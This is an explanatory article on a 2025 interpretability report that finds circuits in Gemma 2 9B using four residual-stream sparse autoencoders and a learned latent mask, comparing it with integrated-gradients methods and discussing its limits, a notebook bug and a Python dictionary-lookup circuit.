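# Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B: the 2025 report by Caples, Nainani, McDougall and rrenaud

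## What problem in circuit finding did the report set out to solve?

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* is a research report in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained neural networks have learned. Diego Caples, Jatin Nainani, Callum McDougall and rrenaud (a username) published it on 10 January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post early work. They claim that a few sparse autoencoders, placed at intervals through a language model, are enough to find the small set of internal concepts the model needs for a task, even in a model as large as Google's Gemma 2 9B. They also claim that a learned on/off mask identifies that set better than the usual method of scoring each concept and keeping the high scorers.

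Caples and colleagues call their report interim. It continues a project from the training phase of Neel Nanda's stream at MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research. In a retrospective on an earlier cohort, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe that phase as three weeks of teaching followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs, which largely decided who went on to the full programme. Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tells applicants on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page that fewer than half of them will get through.

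### Latents and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

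Most neurons (single entries in these vectors) are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things rather than to one concept. This makes them poor units of explanation, and whole attention heads and MLPs have the same problem.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

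f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), in which the function σ sets nearly all entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero number by its own fixed direction and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training penalises the squared distance between x and x̂ and the number of nonzero entries in f(x). Each unit of the resulting dictionary is called a latent. Researchers hope that each latent represents one concept, but the training loss doesn't measure meaning, so people have to check afterwards by looking at the text on which a latent is active.

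Such dictionaries take a lot of compute to train, and most earlier work on modern models had used them on only a single layer. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, an open suite of more than 400 SAEs that covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Producing it took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. The release let small teams use SAEs that they could not have trained themselves.

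A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is enough to perform a given task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it (replace each activation there with a fixed value) and check whether the model still does the task. The fixed value is zero in zero ablation and the activation's average over the task's prompts in mean ablation. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat the standard warning that zero ablation can push a model outside its normal range of activations and break it even when the ablated part was unimportant.

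The usual measure of whether a model "still does the task" is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct next token minus its logit for the incorrect one. In an example from Hanna and colleagues, Mary and John visit a shop, John then hands some milk to somebody, and the model has to supply that person's name. The right answer is "Mary", so the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". When the difference is zero, the model assigns the two names equal probability, and each additional unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7.

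### Sparse feature circuits

The method that Caples and colleagues wanted to improve on comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who built circuits out of latents where earlier work had used heads and neurons. They start from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric that registers the difference, for instance the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then attach an SAE to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, and rewrite each activation as

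x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

where the vᵢ are the directions of the latents, b is a constant, and ε(x) is whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Because they add ε(x) back, the model computes exactly what it did before. Every latent at every token position now counts as a node, and so does every ε(x), which they treat as an error node.

For each node, they estimate the indirect effect, which is how far the metric would move if that node alone took its value from the other prompt. They average these estimates over all pairs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. A similar calculation, with its own threshold, selects the connections between nodes. The selected nodes and connections form a graph, which a person can read by labelling each latent according to the text that activates it or the tokens it promotes.

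Marks and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), using SAEs they trained themselves, and on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from Gemma Scope. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between, say, "has" and "have".

They judged the circuits by faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. There are two versions of this measure in play. Caples and colleagues define it as the plain ratio of the circuit's performance to the model's:

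m(C) / m(M)

Marks and colleagues first subtract a floor:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average metric with only the circuit running, m(M) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average with every node mean-ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, the circuit 2.5, and the fully ablated model 1. The plain ratio is 0.63 and the normalised one is 0.5, because the plain ratio includes the preference that remains when every node is ablated. The two agree when the fully ablated model has no preference between the answers. Marks and colleagues also leave the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, since early nodes tend to respond to particular words that the test prompts may not contain. Faithfulness scores from the two reports are therefore hard to compare.

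Marks and colleagues recovered most of the performance, by their own measure, with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits of neurons needed roughly 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to recover half. This is a large improvement, but 500 nodes is still a lot to read. For the circuits they annotated by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, which lowered faithfulness to 0.21 in both.

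### Estimating a node's effect

Activation patching measures a node's indirect effect directly, by setting the node to its new value, running the rest of the model and measuring the change in the metric. This takes one forward pass per node. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, and testing even these one by one takes a lot of compute. The narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs have about 16,000 latents each.

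Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects together, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, built an automatic circuit finder on the idea. If a is the node's present value, a′ its replacement and m the metric, the estimate is

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇ₐm

The gradient ∇ₐm, taken at a, is the rate at which the metric changes as the node's value starts to move away from a. Multiplying it by the difference a′ − a gives a linear estimate of how much the metric would change if the value became a′. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this estimate for every node in the model.

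The estimate fails when the metric is flat at a, because a zero gradient makes the product zero, however large the true effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give an example in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the node's real value is 2 and its ablated value is 0, ablation changes the output from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching returns (0 − 2) × 0 = 0.

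Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (average of ∇ₐm at N points between a and a′)

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the half of the path where the value is above 1, and 1 for the half where it is below 1. The average gradient is ½, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × ½ = −1, which is correct. When only one number changes, the estimate approaches the exact value as N grows. Marks and colleagues use N = 10.

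Flat spots occur in practice. Syed and colleagues point out that one popular metric, the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's, has a zero gradient at the starting point because it equals zero there and can never go lower. With a different metric, Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they chose IG. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from their own version of IG were at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching.

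IG takes more computing time than attribution patching because it needs N gradient calculations instead of one. Marks and colleagues also cannot process nodes that feed into each other in the same pass, so the computing time rises with the number of SAE sites in sequence. IG was still slow in 2026, when Zhang and Wang's *When Attribution Patching Lies* put it at about 25 GPU-days per task for models of 8 billion parameters and up, in experiments on ordinary model components.

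### Three objections to the existing method

Caples and colleagues first object to the number of SAEs required. Three per layer comes to 126 for the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, and 240 for an 80-layer model such as Llama 70B. They add that the SAEs together usually have more parameters than the model. In the first version of their paper, Marks and colleagues (2024) also named SAE training as the main bottleneck to working on larger models and declared it out of scope. The objection is weaker for Gemma 2 9B, because Google had already trained a full set of SAEs for it. It is stronger for Gemma 2 27B, where Google's Gemma Scope covers only the residual stream of three of the 46 layers. To reduce the number, Caples and colleagues used four SAEs, all in the residual stream.

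Caples and colleagues also object that the method scores each node on its own. An indirect effect measures what happens when one node changes and the rest of the model stays intact, but in a circuit nearly everything else is ablated. If a latent in layer 10 affects the output only through a latent in layer 20, and the first scores just above the threshold while the second scores just below it, the circuit keeps the first even though it can no longer affect the output. They call such latents "orphaned". They suspected that thresholding leaves orphaned latents in the circuit and proposed running IG again inside the finished circuit to check, but had not yet done so. Redundancy can cause the opposite error. When two latents carry the same information, ablating either one changes little, so both may score low and be dropped even though the circuit needs one of them.

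Zhang and Wang use algebra to identify a term missing from every score that moves one node at a time. When two nodes i and j move together, by δᵢ and δⱼ, the combined effect includes the term δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives of the metric with respect to both nodes.

An older algorithm, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), partly avoids the problem by pruning connections step by step and testing again after each step, but Caples and colleagues thought it took too much compute. It was also unclear whether the repeated testing produced better circuits. Syed and colleagues had compared ACDC with simple attribution scores on three tasks, and the simple scores did better on two. But they measured overlap with circuits that people had worked out by hand, and Hanna and colleagues later showed that a circuit can overlap well with a known one and still be unfaithful. The comparison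 therefore doesn't establish which approach gives the more faithful circuit.

The last complaint concerns error nodes. SAEs lose some information at every site. In the 2024 version of their paper, Marks and colleagues put the loss at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. With an SAE at every site, the losses compound until, according to Caples and colleagues, they nearly destroy the model's performance. Adding ε(x) back prevents this, and the circuits of Marks and colleagues depended heavily on it. When they removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance fell severely, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the residual stream is so sensitive because all later layers receive their information through it, whereas any one attention or MLP output is only a small addition to it.

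An error node counts as one node but holds an entire vector that nobody can interpret. If an SAE were so bad that it reconstructed nothing, so that ε(x) = x, a small circuit with one error node per site and token position, and no latents, would reproduce the model perfectly but explain nothing. Real SAEs are far better than this, but Caples and colleagues argue that they have a similar problem. They say a worse SAE pushes more information into the error node, so the circuit needs fewer latents to reach a given faithfulness and appears better.

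This is a fair criticism of any ranking by faithfulness and node count alone. It applies less to what Marks and colleagues published, since they plotted their results both with and without error nodes. They also noticed informally that better SAEs left a smaller share of the total effect to the error nodes, and they suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. Reporting it alongside the node count would expose a bad SAE. Caples and colleagues were stricter and ran all their experiments without error nodes, which can work only if the few SAEs they kept lose little enough information for the model to keep working.

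## How does the method find a circuit with only four autoencoders?

Caples and colleagues attach four SAEs to the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, about ten layers apart, and use no error nodes. At each of these layers, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's residual vectors at every token position. A learned mask selects which latents keep their real values in the reconstruction. These latents are the circuit, and the others get a fixed value.

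### Why four SAEs can be enough

The layout relies on the way a transformer passes information forward. Let h_L stand for the residual vectors at all token positions after layer L. Everything the model computes from then on is a function of them:

output = g(h_L)

where g is the remaining layers and the final conversion into logits. Attention heads in later layers do look back at earlier positions, but whatever they find there also comes from h_L. If an SAE replaces h_L at every position, the later layers have only its latents to work with. Replacing the vector at the last position alone wouldn't achieve this, because attention could fetch the missing information from the other positions.

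The residual stream bypasses an SAE on an attention or MLP output, so that SAE is not a bottleneck of this kind. A complete account using such SAEs needs them at many sites.

The saving is easy to work out. An SAE with M latents for vectors of n numbers has about 2nM parameters, nearly all of them in the encoder and decoder matrices. The Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*, lists a residual stream of 3,584 numbers and 9.24 billion parameters for the 9B model. MLP outputs are as long as the residual stream. For attention, Lieberum and colleagues trained on the joined outputs of all heads, which makes 16 × 256 = 4,096 numbers. Gemma Scope has full sets of SAEs in two widths:

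| Latents per SAE | Three SAEs per layer (126) | Four residual SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 15.5 billion parameters | 0.47 billion |
| 131,072 | 124 billion parameters | 3.8 billion |

Even at the smaller width, the full set has 1.7 times as many parameters as the model, while four SAEs add only 5%. (Caples and colleagues don't state the width they used or the exact layers in the text of their report.) For a model without ready-made SAEs, training only four also takes fewer resources. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk to store activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. At that rate, four sites would need about 400 tebibytes, compared with 12,600 for 126 sites.

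Leaving out the error nodes is riskier, because anything an SAE fails to reconstruct is lost to all later layers. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B by placing their own ordinary residual SAEs every four, six or eight layers and switching them all on together. The eight-layer version has four SAEs, at layers 2, 10, 18 and 26, a layout similar to that of Caples and colleagues. Across the three versions, the model's loss on general text rose by 1.591 to 2.371. Even the smallest increase reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to about a fifth of its original value.

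They trained their SAEs on 500 million tokens, compared with 4 billion or more for Gemma Scope, so Gemma Scope's SAEs may do better. Still, the result suggests that a model with four SAEs and no error nodes is rather damaged. Caples and colleagues report that they recovered significant performance anyway, but they tested narrow tasks, which may need only a small part of the information in the model's activations.

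### Training the mask

Each latent at each token position gets one trainable number, s. Four SAEs of 16,384 latents and a prompt of 30 tokens require about two million of these numbers. Ideally, each would control a switch that is on when s is positive and off otherwise. Gradient descent can't train such a switch, because a small change in s almost never flips it, so the gradient is zero.

Caples and colleagues get around this with continuous sparsification. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) introduced the technique in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* as a way to remove unneeded weights from a network while training it. Caples and colleagues apply it to latents instead. The switch becomes

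m = σ(βs), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and β sets how steep it is. Savarese and colleagues start with β = 1 and raise it exponentially during training, to 500 in their experiments. A latent with s = 0.1 then has m = 0.52 at the start, 0.90 halfway through and 1 at the end. For a latent with s = −0.1, m falls from 0.48 to 0.10 to 0. Early in training, all latents are partly on, and gradient descent can move them either way. Later, the gradient becomes tiny for latents that are nearly on or off, so they stay that way. At the end, they replace the sigmoid with the plain switch, so that every m is exactly 0 or 1.

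The loss has two parts:

loss = (mismatch between the logit differences of circuit and model) + λ · (sum of all m)

Caples and colleagues use the mismatch term to train the circuit to match the model's logit difference. If they had trained it to maximize the difference instead, the mask could have dropped every latent that works against the right answer, and the circuit would have outperformed the model it was supposed to describe.

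The penalty term is the one Savarese and colleagues use. Caples and colleagues confirm that they have a "sparsity multiplier", which corresponds to λ, and that a higher value gives a smaller circuit. They don't give the formula for the mismatch or their values of β in the text.

A constructed example shows how a mask can avoid the "orphaned" latents that thresholding leaves. Suppose a model has two SAEs and five latents, each with a mean of zero. In the first SAE, A = 2 and D = 1.5. In the second, B and C each receive half of A, so both equal 1, and E copies D, so it equals 1.5. The logit difference is B + C + E = 3.5.

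| Latent ablated | Fall in logit difference | Kept at a threshold of 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | yes |
| B | 1 | no |
| C | 1 | no |
| D | 1.5 | yes |
| E | 1.5 | yes |

The threshold keeps A but drops B and C, the latents through which A acts. In the resulting circuit, B and C are zero and the logit difference is only 1.5, all from D and E. Keeping A, B and C would have given 2 with the same number of latents. Better estimates wouldn't help, because everything here is linear and IG would estimate each effect exactly.

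With a mask, switching A on while B and C are off adds λ to the loss without improving the match. The set {A, D, E} therefore has a higher loss than {D, E} for any positive λ. Gradient descent may still settle on a set that isn't the best one, but unlike a threshold, the loss penalizes orphans.

The penalty's known weakness is that it can leave out latents that matter. A commenter on the report by Caples and colleagues compared the mask to lasso regression, a statistical method that uses the same kind of penalty to set most coefficients to zero. Lasso tends to keep only one variable from a group that interact strongly, and it can miss variables that matter only in combination. A mask could likewise keep only one of two latents that carry the same information. The circuit would still perform well, but it wouldn't show that the model has a second copy of that information.

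### Mean ablation and templatic data

When the mask switches a latent off, Caples and colleagues set it to its average value at that token position across the task's prompts. They prefer this to zero ablation because they want the circuit to contain only what differs between prompts. Suppose a latent for "this is Python" has the value 8 at some position in every prompt of a coding task. Its average is also 8, so ablating it changes nothing and the mask can drop it. Zero ablation would remove the information that the text is Python, so the mask would have to keep this latent and every other one that represents a constant fact required for the task.

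Mean ablation makes circuits smaller, but they then show only how the model tells one prompt of the task from another. The averages supply everything the prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't show how the model recognises Python.

When a commenter asked how performance would change under zero ablation, Caples and colleagues repeated their reason but gave no measurements. A later paper by Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gives some idea of how large circuits are under zero ablation. They studied how Gemma 2 2B writes poems and code, with an SAE on the MLP output of each of its 26 layers. They needed 20,000 to 30,000 latents, counted separately at each position, to recover 60% of the model's prediction. Their model, SAEs and selection method all differed from those of Caples and colleagues, so these numbers can't be attributed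 to zero ablation alone.

Averaging by position makes sense only for templatic data, where all prompts share one template and each position always plays the same role. If the name that a program looks up is always token 40, the average at token 40 is an average over names. If the prompts varied in structure, that average would mix names with brackets and numbers, and a separate mask for token 40 would be meaningless. For such data, Caples and colleagues say they would have to use zero ablation and a single mask for all positions. They suggest training a classifier that assigns each token a role, along with one mask per role, but they hadn't built it. They point out that many of the more complicated tasks they would like to study don't fit a template.

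A reader who was reusing their shared notebook also found a bug in the code that computes the averages. The code updates a running mean after every prompt:

mean ← mean + (x − mean) / n

This is correct if n is the number of prompts so far, but the notebook uses the index of the current batch. Throughout the first batch n is 1, so each prompt overwrites the one before. In later batches n grows far too slowly, so recent prompts get too much weight.

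The effect on the weights has a simple form. Each update in batch k multiplies the weight of everything before it by (k − 1)/k. When these factors are multiplied together, most of them cancel, and with K batches of B prompts the first k batches end up with a combined weight of

(k/K)ᴮ

when it should be k/K. The notebook runs 40 batches of 16 prompts. The first 20 batches should make up half of the mean, but their weight is 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.00002. The last five batches make up 88%. The result is about as noisy as a correct mean over 77 prompts, although the code processes 640, and its standard error is 2.9 times what it should be.

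If the prompts are in random order, the faulty mean is still right on average. In the reader's simulation, which used 104 random numbers in batches of 8, the errors did centre on zero, but their spread was larger than the expected 0.1. By the same algebra, the spread should be about 0.2.

For most latents, this error is modest. The mean is off by roughly 0.11 standard deviations of the latent's activation, compared with 0.04 for a correctly computed mean. The error could be serious for a latent that is active on only a few prompts, because its mean depends on whether one of those prompts came near the end. Training the mask with the same faulty means may compensate for part of the error. The bug's effect on the published results is unknown.

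### What the layout leaves out

The method selects latents but, unlike that of Marks and colleagues, doesn't find the connections between them. When a commenter asked where the lines in the circuit diagrams came from, Caples and colleagues said the lines only show the direction of attention in the architecture, and they revised the diagram to make this clearer. They hope to add connections later by estimating how strongly each latent responds to small changes in earlier ones, perhaps using a second mask to select among the connections.

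Oliver Daniels, a PhD student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected that skipping layers is unprincipled. He argued that keeping all the latents of a single SAE on the model's last layer would reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, but would leave us with practically no idea how the model had computed those latents. He also found the bottleneck argument rather trivial, since any layer of the residual stream contains everything that later layers need. But he called scaling SAE circuits to a large model "a notable achievement".

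Caples and colleagues replied that the SAEs work as interpretable bottlenecks. If researchers can interpret the few latents that matter before and after a block of layers, they can describe what the block does in terms of its input and output. Caples and colleagues conceded that their circuits may miss how or when the model computes something.

Their reply defends a limited claim well. Four SAEs divide the 42 layers into five blocks, and the circuit describes what passes between the blocks. That can be enough to notice that a model relies on the wrong cue, but not to explain the algorithm inside a block. Daniels's example is the case where one block contains the whole model.

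The number and position of the SAEs presumably affect how much the circuits miss. Caples and colleagues wrote that they weren't sure how to choose either, and they promised to compare different placements. No such comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026. Nainani's LessWrong page lists only the original report, and in other work Nainani and colleagues used SAEs at every layer.

The layout also makes some circuits larger. If an early layer computes something that only the last layers use, the circuit needs a latent for it in every SAE along the way, even when the layers in between do nothing with it. This enlarged the circuits for a task that requires the model to keep track of names.

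As a remedy, Caples and colleagues proposed "Layer Output Buffer SAEs". If the residual stream is a after layer 10 and b after layer 20, such an SAE would learn to reconstruct b − a, the sum of what layers 11 to 20 added. Later SAEs would then not need a latent for a name from an early layer. A single buffer SAE isn't a bottleneck, because the later layers also receive a, which bypasses it. But the differences add up to the whole stream, so a set of buffer SAEs starting from the first layer could in principle account for all of it.

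They hadn't tried this, but Poduval and colleagues later tested something close to it. They predicted b from a with a fitted linear map plus a constant, then trained the SAE on the difference between b and the prediction. Subtracting a itself is the special case where the predicted b equals a. In the test on Gemma 2 9B described above, this roughly halved the damage from using several SAEs at once, with loss rising by 0.743 to 1.093. That supports the idea that ordinary residual SAEs use much of their capacity on information carried over from earlier layers.

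Poduval and colleagues didn't look for circuits, so their results don't yet show that such SAEs give better ones. In one test on a smaller model, which ablated latents to remove a misleading cue, ordinary SAEs usually did better. Poduval and colleagues also leave open how to choose the layers.

### What later tools chose

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library, instead uses a dictionary at every layer. These dictionaries are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but read an MLP's input and predict its output. If the attention patterns and a few other nonlinear steps stay fixed at their values for one prompt, each latent's input depends linearly on the latents before it, so the library can calculate the strength of every connection exactly. It works on a single prompt, so it doesn't require a template or averages. It supports models of up to 14 billion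 parameters. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk until they are needed.

These graphs have the connections that the four-SAE circuits lack, but they bring back error nodes. They also fix the attention patterns in advance, so they often miss latents that matter because they affect where the model attends. A mask over residual latents can keep such a latent because the model recomputes attention on every run, but the circuit won't show what the latent does.

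McDougall, who co-wrote the Gemma 9B report, later led *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's successor to Gemma Scope. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each model, the team also trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that span several layers, on just four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each crosscoder latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. A single latent could therefore represent a name throughout the model, whereas four separate SAEs would need four latents.

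They trained transcoders that span all layers only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, because the size of these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers. They still list extending the circuit-finding method of Marks and colleagues to larger models as an open problem.

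## What did the circuits show on the four tasks?

On all four tasks, the learned mask recovered more of Gemma 2 9B's performance than IG did with the same number of latents, though the margin varied a lot. Caples and colleagues explained only one of the circuits, the one for looking up names in a Python dictionary.

### The tasks

Two of the tasks ask the model to predict what Python will print. Caples and colleagues chose them because, they say, only models with more than 2 billion parameters can do them. In the dictionary task, the prompt defines a dictionary of names and ages, then looks up a name:

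```
>>> age = {"Bob":12, "Alice":15, "Rob":13, "Jackson":11, "Tom": 19}
>>> age["Bob"]
```

The next token should be "1", the first digit of Bob's age. If the last line looks up "Maria" instead, Python prints an error message that starts with "Traceback".

The list task works the same way. With `scores = [1, 4, 6, 8, 3, 6]`, the line `scores[4]` gives 3, because Python counts from zero, and `scores[8]` gives an error, because the list has only six entries. Both 4 and 8 occur in the list, so the model can't distinguish the two cases by checking whether the number appeared earlier.

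The third task is subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, which Marks and colleagues had used as their main test. The next word should be "is" after "The carpenter that the dancers praise" and "are" after "The carpenters that the dancers praise". The noun nearest the verb is "dancers" in both prompts, so the model has to match the verb to the subject instead, which even Pythia-70M can do.

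The last task, indirect object identification (IOI), is a stress test. It is the task in Hanna and colleagues' Mary and John example, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Earlier research on GPT-2 small had traced the ability to complete these prompts to attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the remaining one to the end of the sentence. Caples and colleagues expected their method to do badly here because it places SAEs only in the residual stream.

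### How the mask compared with IG

The gap between the two methods was widest on dictionary lookup, where IG recovered less than half of the model's performance. This task also needed more latents than the others for a circuit to work well. On list indexing, the mask gave more faithful circuits at every size. The two methods were closer on agreement, though the mask's circuits were still smaller and more faithful.

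The mask also did better on IOI, but the circuits were large. Caples and colleagues found many latents for individual names in them. Each name needs a latent in all four SAEs, so if 50 names had their own latents, the circuit would need at least 200 nodes for names alone.

The main result is a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 latents. Caples and colleagues report this for "one circuit" but don't say in their text which task it performs. The dictionary task and IOI seem unlikely because of how many latents they needed. List indexing and agreement are better candidates, but this is a guess. A reader might connect the figure with the dictionary task because the summary gives it just before a remark about adversarial prompts.

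A person can read twenty latents in an afternoon, which is an advantage, but the total is low partly because the circuits use so few SAEs. One of the agreement circuits has 55 nodes in four SAEs, or about 14 per SAE. The agreement circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated in Gemma 2 2B has 223 nodes in 78 SAEs, or only about three per SAE.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found that the number of nodes their circuits needed depended heavily on the layers in which they ablated latents. They adapted the method of Marks and colleagues to Gemma 1 2B and studied in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small". When they ablated latents in layers 10 to 17, their circuits needed about 500 nodes to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6. Restricting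 ablation to layers 11 and 12 was enough on its own to cut this to between 10 and 60 nodes. Their scores aren't comparable with those for Gemma 9B because they used zero ablation and the normalised measure of faithfulness.

### Was IG a fair baseline?

The comparison favours the mask because Caples and colleagues train it to match the model's logit difference, then judge it by the ratio of the circuit's logit difference to the model's. IG ranks the latents once, without correcting the ranking afterwards. Iterated IG, which they propose as future work, would be a closer comparison. It would remove only the lowest-scoring latents, score the rest again, and repeat.

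IG's failure to reach 50% on dictionary lookup is also hard to interpret without knowing how well the model does with all four SAEs attached and every latent on. With a low enough threshold, IG keeps every latent that matters and should do about as well as the model does with every latent on. So either IG would have passed 50% with a larger circuit, or the SAEs hurt performance so much that the mask can only do better by leaving out harmful latents. In the second case, part of the mask's advantage over IG would come from compensating for bad reconstructions.

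The type of SAE may have put IG at a further disadvantage. As Lieberum and colleagues explain, Gemma Scope's SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here z is the encoder's raw value for a latent, and θ is a positive threshold learned separately for each latent. If θ = 2, the latent's value jumps from 0 to 2 as z passes 2.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced an SAE with the same kind of jump in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, and warned that it causes problems for IG as Marks and colleagues use it. Sam Marks replied on LessWrong that IG should work well with enough steps to sample points close to the jump on both sides. Another reader objected that IG only uses derivatives, which don't reflect the jump at all, and Marks agreed.

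A small example shows why more steps don't help. Suppose a latent in an early SAE has the value 3, and a latent in a later SAE receives this value as its z, with θ = 2. The metric equals the later latent's value. Ablating the early latent to 0 changes the metric from 3 to 0, an effect of −3. Along the path from 3 to 0, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is ⅓ and IG returns (0 − 3) × ⅓ = −1. IG misses the other −2, which comes from the jump at z = θ. If the early latent starts at 2.1, the true effect is −2.1 but IG returns −0.1, so a threshold would probably discard a latent with a large effect.

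Marks and colleagues also used Gemma Scope's SAEs, but avoided this problem by including error nodes. When a later latent jumps from 0 to 2, the SAE's error changes by the opposite amount, so the sum is still the original activation. They also set the gradients to pass through each SAE as if it weren't there. Without error nodes, the jump would distort the scores in every SAE except the last, which has no SAE after it. The distortion may be worse at greater depth. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots the thresholds in Gemma 2 2B, and they seem to rise from layer to layer.

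Applying this argument to the Gemma 9B results is an inference. Caples and colleagues don't name Gemma Scope, although it is the obvious source of SAEs for this model, and none of their commenters raised the problem. The argument also can't fully explain the mask's lead, because mask training relies on gradients that miss the same jumps. But mask training can recover, because each step runs the circuit again, so if a later latent has switched off, the next loss and gradient reflect this. Ablating a sample of latents one at a time and comparing the true effects with IG's estimates would test the argument directly. Marks and colleagues made such a comparison on 30 prompts, but for Pythia, whose SAEs have no jump.

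Marks raised a different doubt in the comments on the Gemma 9B report. As he understood it, the mask was the same technique as subnetwork probing, an older method that had performed about as well as ACDC in earlier tests, where ACDC had done slightly worse than attribution patching. He asked why the ranking had changed. He suggested that the earlier tests might have compared a method that removes connections with one that removes nodes, or that masks might work better with SAE latents. To test the second explanation, he proposed repeating the experiment with neurons.

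Caples and colleagues replied that the earlier tests had measured overlap with known circuits, while theirs measured faithfulness. They thought the use of SAE latents quite possibly explained most of the difference. They wanted to try neurons but hadn't, so their results support only the conclusion that a trained mask beats a single pass of IG when the nodes are latents in a few residual SAEs and there are no error nodes.

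### The dictionary circuit

In the dictionary circuit, Caples and colleagues found latents that activate on tokens that have already occurred in the prompt. They infer that the model uses these "duplicate token" latents to determine whether a key exists. If the name in the last line is a duplicate, the model predicts the corresponding age, and otherwise it predicts "Traceback".

This rule gives the right answer as long as names appear only as keys. But the latents respond to any repeated token, so Caples and colleagues predicted that the model would make a mistake if the name appeared in the dictionary as a value. They first gave it a valid prompt:

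```
>>> age = {"Isabella": 19, "Emma": 18, "Tom": 17, "Ethan": 18, "Ava": 12}
>>> age["Ethan"]
```

Then they swapped names and ages, so that the dictionary contained entries such as `18: "Ethan"`, and kept the last line. (They also changed Emma's age to 11, since two entries can't share the key 18.) The keys are now numbers, so looking up "Ethan" causes an error. The full model, with no SAEs or masks, gave these probabilities:

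| Next token | Valid prompt | Reversed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| `1` | 95.00% | 66.12% |
| `'` | at most 0.28% | 10.29% |
| `>>>` | 2.56% | 8.96% |
| `Traceback` | at most 0.28% | 7.80% |

(For the valid prompt, they print only the three most likely tokens, and the third has 0.28%.)

The correct answer came fourth, as the circuit had led them to expect. This is decent evidence for the circuit, because they used it to predict a mistake on a type of prompt that wasn't in their template. The mistake is also strange, because every value in the reversed dictionary is a name, so even a successful lookup would print a quotation mark first, not a "1".

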